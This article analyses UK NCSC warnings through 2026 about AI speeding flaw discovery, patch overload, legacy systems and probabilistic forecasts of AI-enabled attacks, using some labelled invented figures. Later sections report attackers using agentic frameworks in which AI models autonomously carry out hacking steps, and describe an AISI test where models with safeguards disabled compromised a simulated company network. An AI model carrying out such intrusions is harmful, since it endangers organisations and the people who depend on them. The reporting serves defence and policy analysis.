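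Releasing a fix endangers customers who do not install it, because an attacker can compare the program before and after the update and work out what was wrong with the old version. They can then write an exploit and look for organisations still running that version. AI can help with both the comparison and the exploit, which shortens the time between a patch and the first attacks. Installing patches does not speed up in the same way, because somebody often has to test them, schedule downtime and deal with whatever they break. *The day after the zero-days* (2026), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, describes the same imbalance, in which the discovery of flaws grows with the computing budget but the capacity to apply patches does not.

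An example with invented figures shows how this affects a company that must install important patches within 14 days, a common deadline that advice published by the Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) called a "hard requirement". The company always patches on the last day allowed, while a second company patches on day 2. The figures count the days on which an exploit exists and the company has not patched.

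| Exploit appears after | Exposure if the company patches on day 14 | Exposure if the company patches on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4 days | 0 days |
| 3 days | 11 days | 0 days |
| 1 day | 13 days | 1 day |

The first company always follows its rule, yet its exposure more than triples when attackers need 1 day instead of 10. Total exposure also grows with the number of patches. Ten flaws with 4 days of exposure each make 40 flaw-days, whereas fifty flaws with 13 days each make 650. Attackers never develop exploits for most flaws, so these totals exaggerate the danger, but the company does not know in advance which flaws will be exploited. Horne told Sky News that the time allowed for critical patches was coming down from days "to minutes". No company can test an update by hand that fast, so a deadline of minutes would in practice mean automatic updates.

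Whitehouse therefore told organisations to expose less to the internet, then patch their systems, starting at the edge of the network and working inwards, according to *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (Paganini, 2026). He said they should turn on automatic updates where they can, and "hot patching", which fixes a program without restarting it. Where they cannot automate, they should rank updates by risk, and patch at once if attackers are already using a critical flaw. He made an exception to updating by default for safety-critical systems, where a faulty update could injure someone.

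The wave could be seen in Microsoft's monthly releases, which fixed at least 77 vulnerabilities in March 2026, nearly 200 in June, 570 in July and more than 1,400 in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Time to Patch* (2026). The number dipped to 398 in August and to almost 1,100 in November, but even the August figure was about five times March's. Microsoft put the increase down partly to AI. These are flaws fixed, not attacks, so in one sense the increase is good news. But security experts said in September that many organisations were already struggling to test and install so many fixes. In October, two critical flaws in the web programming language PHP affected nearly 70% of websites, and experts said that working exploits existed on the day that sites were rushing to update.

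### Systems that nobody can patch

Faster patching doesn't protect a product whose maker has stopped supporting it. In the table above, the exposure ends on the day the company installs the patch. If no patch comes, the exposure lasts until the company removes the product or cuts it off from attackers. AI can find flaws in old software as easily as in new, and a fix for the current version may reveal a flaw that is also in an unsupported version.

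Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that attackers will concentrate on old software if defenders can find flaws in it but cannot reliably fix them. Whitehouse told organisations to replace unsupported technology or bring it back into support, especially where it faces the internet.

Whitehouse returned to the limits of patching on a podcast on 18 May. Wilson and Gray (2026), in *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, summarise his view that "patch faster" is not enough, and that organisations also need to expose less to the internet and design their networks better. He recommended that suppliers design out memory safety flaws, the more lasting remedy from the NCSC's 2024 review.

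### Harm first, benefit later

Whitehouse had expected a painful transition even before Mythos. On 9 October 2025 he spoke at the UK Cyber Flywheel, an event at the National Theatre in London for about 150 founders, investors, security chiefs and officials, according to Harmonic Security's *Open letter* (2025). He said AI would hurt a "whole swathe" of the economy before it brought a net benefit.

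Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told the Infosecurity Europe conference in London on 2 June 2026 that he had become less sceptical over the past year about how much AI mattered to cyber security. He called the present a point of "maximum uncertainty", in which too many things were changing at once to predict what came next, according to Computer Weekly's *Infosecurity Europe 2026* (2026). He said this was perhaps the first time in more than thirty years in the field that he was not sure where it was going.

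Chichester was also the only one of the three NCSC officials to say the benefit was already happening. In remarks quoted in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026), he said government teams were using frontier models to find vulnerabilities that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find. He thought the models could give many more organisations access to red teaming and similar tests. Chichester is well placed to know, but he did not say how many flaws the teams had found, how long the work now took or how many they had fixed.

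Horne was still optimistic, but less so than Oswald, who in 2024 had been sure of a net benefit. Horne spoke of an "opportunity" for one and attached conditions, and in his article he said that AI's ability to find flaws could "ultimately" be good for security. In a joint statement on 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) likewise wrote that AI would help defence "over time" but was already making threats faster and more sophisticated. They added that frontier models would transform cyber security within months, not years.

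The newer version is more believable because it explains why defenders might suffer first and gain later. Old software contains a large stock of flaws, and attackers benefit while defenders work through it. If suppliers use AI to check new code before they sell it, they will add fewer flaws and the stock will eventually shrink. But programmers increasingly let AI write the code, a practice known as vibe coding. In March 2026 Horne told the RSA Conference in San Francisco that this could make software safer if the industry quickly developed safeguards. The NCSC wrote in a blog post published to coincide with the speech that AI-generated code currently posed "intolerable risks" for many organisations. If the new code is as bad as the old, and there is much more of it, the difficult period for defenders may not end.

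Attackers were slower to take advantage of the models than the warnings implied. Stuart McKenzie of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, told the June conference that attackers had worked together in early 2026 to find a zero-day in a content management platform, but Google learned of it and helped the supplier release a patch in time. In July, Wilson (2026), in *What to do 'til the bugpocalypse gets here*, described the expected flood of attacks as "late-running", because attackers did not yet seem able to make full use of the models. The delay gave defenders extra time, but Wilson's guest, Brad Arkin, thought the industry was spending too much of it fixing individual bugs and too little eliminating whole classes of them.

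### Who can afford the basics

Horne's advice is hardest to follow for the organisations with the least money. A large bank already has people who test and install patches, and may have had early access to Mythos, while a small manufacturer may have one IT contractor and a machine controlled by a fifteen-year-old computer. Anthony Young, chief executive of the security company Bridewell, told Infosecurity Magazine that security budgets were under severe pressure and that most organisations were still struggling to put basic controls in place. A commentator warned in the blog series *CYBERUK 2026* that Horne's emphasis on fundamentals could lead to a "two-speed cyber economy", much like the digital divide the NCSC had forecast a year earlier.

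AI tools will not close this gap by themselves, because a firm that is already behind on patching gains little from finding more flaws. In June 2026 guidance, the NCSC said that using AI to look for vulnerabilities works only if an organisation has the processes and resources to deal with what it finds, including false alarms (Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*).

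The NCSC answers that much of the basic work is cheap. Its guidance, its Cyber Action Toolkit for small businesses and its Early Warning service, which alerts members to possible attacks, are all free. Automatic updates cost little to turn on and save staff time, and Whitehouse's ranking of what to patch first is meant for organisations that cannot do everything. Chichester told his audience that even incomplete measures would get them "match fit". The government's £90 million adds some direct help, but divided equally among the UK's more than five million small businesses, it would come to less than £20 each.

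That is a fair answer for an office that runs on laptops and online services, where the supplier does most of the patching, but a poor one for organisations that depend on old equipment. A clinic whose scanner runs on an unsupported operating system can take the scanner off the internet and turn on automatic updates everywhere else, but it will eventually need the money for a new scanner.

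## The forecast for 2028 and the call to replace old technology, June to December 2026

Horne spent the second half of 2026 arguing that organisations like that clinic had to find the money. He tied the argument to a forecast for 2028, which the NCSC worded more strongly in November than in June.

### From "likely" to "highly likely"

On 17 June Horne lectured at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. According to Computer Weekly, he said hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical national infrastructure. He also gave the NCSC's assessment, recorded in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale across that infrastructure. Legacy technology is old equipment and software that an organisation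 still relies on, often after the maker has stopped supporting it.

On 3 November the NCSC published its Annual Review and a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the NCSC now judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. On the probability yardstick, its estimate rose from about 55–75% to about 80–90%.

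The June and November forecasts describe different events, so the NCSC had not necessarily become more pessimistic. The June forecast comes true only if attackers exploit old technology "at scale". A single ransomware attack anywhere in the infrastructure, even a failed one, would fulfil the November forecast.

A made-up calculation shows how much this matters. The government recognises 13 sectors of critical national infrastructure, according to Parliament's science research office, POST. Suppose each sector has a 15% chance of such an attack by 2028, independently of the others. The chance of no attacks is 0.85 to the power of 13, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one is about 88%, which counts as "highly likely". The chance that attackers hit seven or more sectors is only about 0.1%. Real sectors share software and suppliers, so attacks would cluster and the chance of seven or more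 would be higher. Even then, "highly likely" would not describe the chance that a particular water company is attacked.

Some of the press coverage omitted the probability. The headline of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presented the attacks as certain, although the Associated Press report beneath it used the words "will likely". An 80–90% forecast leaves a 10–20% chance that no such attacks happen. The headline of Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026) was closer, but anyone who applied the yardstick to it would have arrived at too low a probability. The agency was partly responsible, because the headline of its press release, the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years" without giving a probability.

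The main judgements of November, with the percentages from the yardstick, were:

| Judgement | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will act as a "force multiplier" | Almost certain | about 95% or more |
| States and criminals will use AI to increase the scale and efficiency of their operations by 2028 | Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
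| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| China intends to use AI against critical infrastructure | Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| AI will fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors | Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |

The last judgement comes from the summary of the Review's chapter on AI, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). In its strict sense, "unlikely" here means at least a one-in-four chance that AI will change what hostile states and criminals want. That is surprisingly high, so the summary may be using the word in its everyday sense.

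### Faster versions of old methods

According to ABC News, the NCSC thought attackers were more likely to use AI to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. It also expected them to use AI mainly to speed up their work, not to hand entire attacks to autonomous systems (O'Sullivan, 2026, *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*).

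The record for the twelve months to August 2026 supports this. Most successful attacks relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen passwords or social engineering. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began when an attacker exploited a public-facing application or remote access service, sent a phishing message or misused a valid account.

Playing down new vulnerabilities is consistent with Mythos having found thousands of them that year, because attackers can benefit from flaws that others discover. The patch wave gives them a growing list of known flaws for little effort. Horne said in November that the team behind Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month.

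### "Tech on the cheap"

Horne opened his speech launching the Review with the story of a woman running for a tube train, whose life goes one of two ways depending on whether she catches it. He meant that the country was at a similar point. He warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, though "real prospect" has no fixed probability.

Horne's explanation was economic: "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap" (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Organisations had kept systems running after support for them ended and put off upgrades for the sake of "cost efficiency". Horne thought AI had made it possible to find and exploit the resulting weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale, but had not created them. He told executives that if they failed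 to act, they would have to explain themselves to customers and staff when there was no food on the shelves and the lights were off.

The word "collectively" is important, because the people who save money on old technology are often not the people who pay when it fails. Suppose a company could replace an old control system for the equivalent of £200,000 a year. A serious attack on the old system would do £10 million of damage, of which the company would bear 30% and its customers and suppliers the rest. (All these figures are invented.)

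| Chance of a serious attack in a year | Expected annual cost to everyone | Expected annual cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £100,000 | £30,000 |
| 4% | £400,000 | £120,000 |
| 8% | £800,000 | £240,000 |

If the chance is 1%, keeping the old system is sensible, and Horne's phrase "got away with" describes it fairly. If AI raises the chance to 8%, replacing the system is in the company's own interest, and a good speech might be enough to persuade it. At 4%, replacement is worthwhile for the country but not for the company, so even a manager who understood the risk perfectly would delay it.

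The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how far the damage can spread. The company reported direct costs of about £196 million. The attack also hit its suppliers, and the NCSC said it was one reason the UK economy grew by only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year.

Organisations also leave known flaws unfixed. Ransomware crippled Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, in November 2023. O'Sullivan reports that auditors later traced many of the vulnerabilities behind the attack to problems identified in 2021–22 but not fixed.

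In a BBC interview in early December, Horne called for every large organisation to have a technology renewal programme that reported to its board, and said they needed a plan by Monday lunchtime, according to Ingham (2026), in *NCSC head warns AI is exposing years of underinvestment in technology*. A board can find out by then who is responsible for the old equipment and whether they have a budget, though replacing a hospital's scanners or a water company's pumps would take longer. Having the programme report to the board is probably the more useful part of his demand, since the board can weigh the cost of replacement against the risk.

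Replacing old technology would not stop every attack, because two of the four common ways into large organisations, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, also work against new equipment. Newer systems usually make it easier to add stronger login checks, but attackers can still trick staff into giving away their passwords.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of 2026, the evidence did not yet bear out the NCSC's warnings. On 21 September Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in a blog post that AI would help attackers more than defenders for the time being. When Martin (2026) reported the post in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line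 with the number of flaws.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Chismon, the incident handler Kris B and the data scientist Ellen T announced this in a blog post. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the post in detail. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model plan and carry out a series of hacking steps. Developers had built the frameworks for red teaming, and attackers were combining them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October.

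Compared with human attackers, the frameworks worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. But they gave a typical attacker no new capability and exploited no new weaknesses. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. It said organisations could have prevented nearly everything it had seen by following established good practice.

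This fits the November forecast closely. It also gives some support to Horne's claim that the basics matter more than ever, because an AI agent can take minutes to find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But the NCSC gave no number for the rise. A rise in AI-assisted attacks also doesn't have to mean a rise in attacks overall, since some criminals may have switched to better tools. That could be why experts at the start of November had not noticed a surge.

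The two critical PHP flaws of October fit the case for replacing old technology less well. Researchers found the flaws, which could have let an attacker control a web server without a password, with the help of AI. Edinburgh's council took its website offline as a precaution. The flaws were old but unknown, so even an organisation that had installed every update was vulnerable until the emergency fix arrived. A renewal programme would not have removed them, although an organisation that knows what software it runs can install a fix sooner. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

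The prime minister also called an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled". That label could cover anything from a well-written phishing email to an agent that broke into the network on its own, so by itself it is weak evidence of what difference AI made.

### The test of 1 December

The November assessment's expectation that attackers would not hand whole attacks to autonomous systems already looks doubtful. On 1 December, Peter Haigh of the NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* to new test results from the AI Security Institute (AISI).

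With the NCSC's help, AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy that followed many good security practices. AISI had planted a flaw in earlier test networks for the models to find, but not in this one. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in and completed the attack in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In April, Mythos had completed what was then AISI's hardest test in three of ten attempts.

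The network had no security team, real users or cloud systems, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do. The NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. However, it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that did not meet Cyber Essentials or its more demanding counterpart, the Cyber Assessment Framework.

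Criminals may not use a model to run a whole attack, even if it can. But the NCSC expected openly available models to reach comparable ability during 2027, well inside the forecast period. In May 2025 it had put the chance of fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 at only about 25–35%.

In December, the NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that they should patch internet-facing systems within hours. It said they should plan to replace or remove any such system that they could not scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that somebody might already have broken in.

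### Why the incident counts cannot settle the matter

The NCSC counts the incidents it helps manage in each year to the end of August. An incident is "nationally significant" if it is in the top three categories of the agency's severity scale, which POST lists as national cyber emergencies, highly significant incidents and significant incidents.

| Year to 31 August | Incidents the NCSC handled | Nationally significant | Share |
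|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The 2025 figure was a record, and Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) treated it as a warning. A year later the figure had fallen by 61%, while AI models had become much better at hacking. It would be foolish to conclude that AI had made the country safer, or to blame AI for the rise in 2025.

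The scale measures how much harm an incident does, not the attacker's methods. Victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, because a phishing email looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Even a complete record of attackers' tools would not show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. The latest count stops on 31 August 2026, just before the rise that the NCSC reported in November.

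The figures also appear inconsistent. At CYBERUK in April 2026, Horne said the agency was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick (2026). About 33 weeks of the counting year had passed by then, so that rate would already have produced more than 130 incidents, but the NCSC's final total was 80. Horne may have been quoting the previous year's average, or the agency may have changed how it classifies incidents. Until the NCSC explains the difference, the fall is hard to interpret.

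Horne also said at RUSI that 200 incidents had affected critical national infrastructure "and its supporting ecosystem" between January and May 2026. That count includes less serious incidents, so it cannot be compared with the figure of 80.

### Advice and compulsion

Some analysts thought Horne put too much weight on hostile states, because criminals had caused more disruption in Britain in 2025. The attacks on the retailers and Jaguar Land Rover are good evidence for this view. Horne had also told CYBERUK that criminal threats such as ransomware were still the most common risk to organisations. His three-quarters figure covered attacks on critical infrastructure, which largely excludes carmakers and supermarkets. A state may break into such infrastructure and wait for years without disrupting anything. The disagreement matters little for the advice about old technology because, according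 to Martin, the NCSC found that state-linked hackers also often got in through flaws that victims could have patched.

Other critics doubted that the government was moving fast enough. In November a House of Lords committee criticised its preparations and MPs warned in a survey that the country was not ready for future threats, according to Kelly (2026) in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*.

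The government had now funded Jarvis's plan for national AI defences, which had no budget in April. The plan had become Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents with £60 million for its first phase, which will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC will provide the platform, and companies and open-source developers will build the agents. Another £70 million will pay for a centre called NERV, which will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. An earlier trial on government networks, Project DROMOS, had found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical.

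Galbraith (2026), in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argued that the programmes would depend on execution as well as technology. The NCSC had described the same difficulty in June, when it warned that looking for flaws helps only those who can fix them. Cyber Shield also faces the objection Chismon raised in September, that autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose AI agent makes a mistake can usually try again, but a defender's agent that makes one might shut down a hospital system.

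In the Review, the NCSC still maintained that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour, though it added that the advantage was "not a given". This is a better argument than Oswald's 2024 assertion, which gave no reasons, but the right to change a system is of little use to an owner who cannot afford to change it.

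Ministers were prepared to compel some organisations to act. According to O'Sullivan, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend cyber regulation to data centres, critical suppliers and companies that run other organisations' IT. It would also require regulated organisations to tell the NCSC about a significant incident within 24 hours, and strengthen regulators' enforcement powers. The autumn budget promised a consultation on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products, which is close to what the NCSC had proposed in 2024. But a consultation was only an early step towards a law, and the NCSC was by then asking organisations to patch within hours.

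Ministers would not legally require developers to test AI models. Ingham reports that Reynolds, speaking for the government, rejected new AI laws at the time of Horne's interview. A legal duty would have given AISI the right to examine powerful models before release, so it would not have to depend on developers' cooperation. It would have done much less about the attacks of autumn 2026, in which criminals used open models and stolen access that a British law would struggle to control. Requiring operators to replace unsupported systems would help whichever model an attacker used, but somebody would still have to pay for the replacements.
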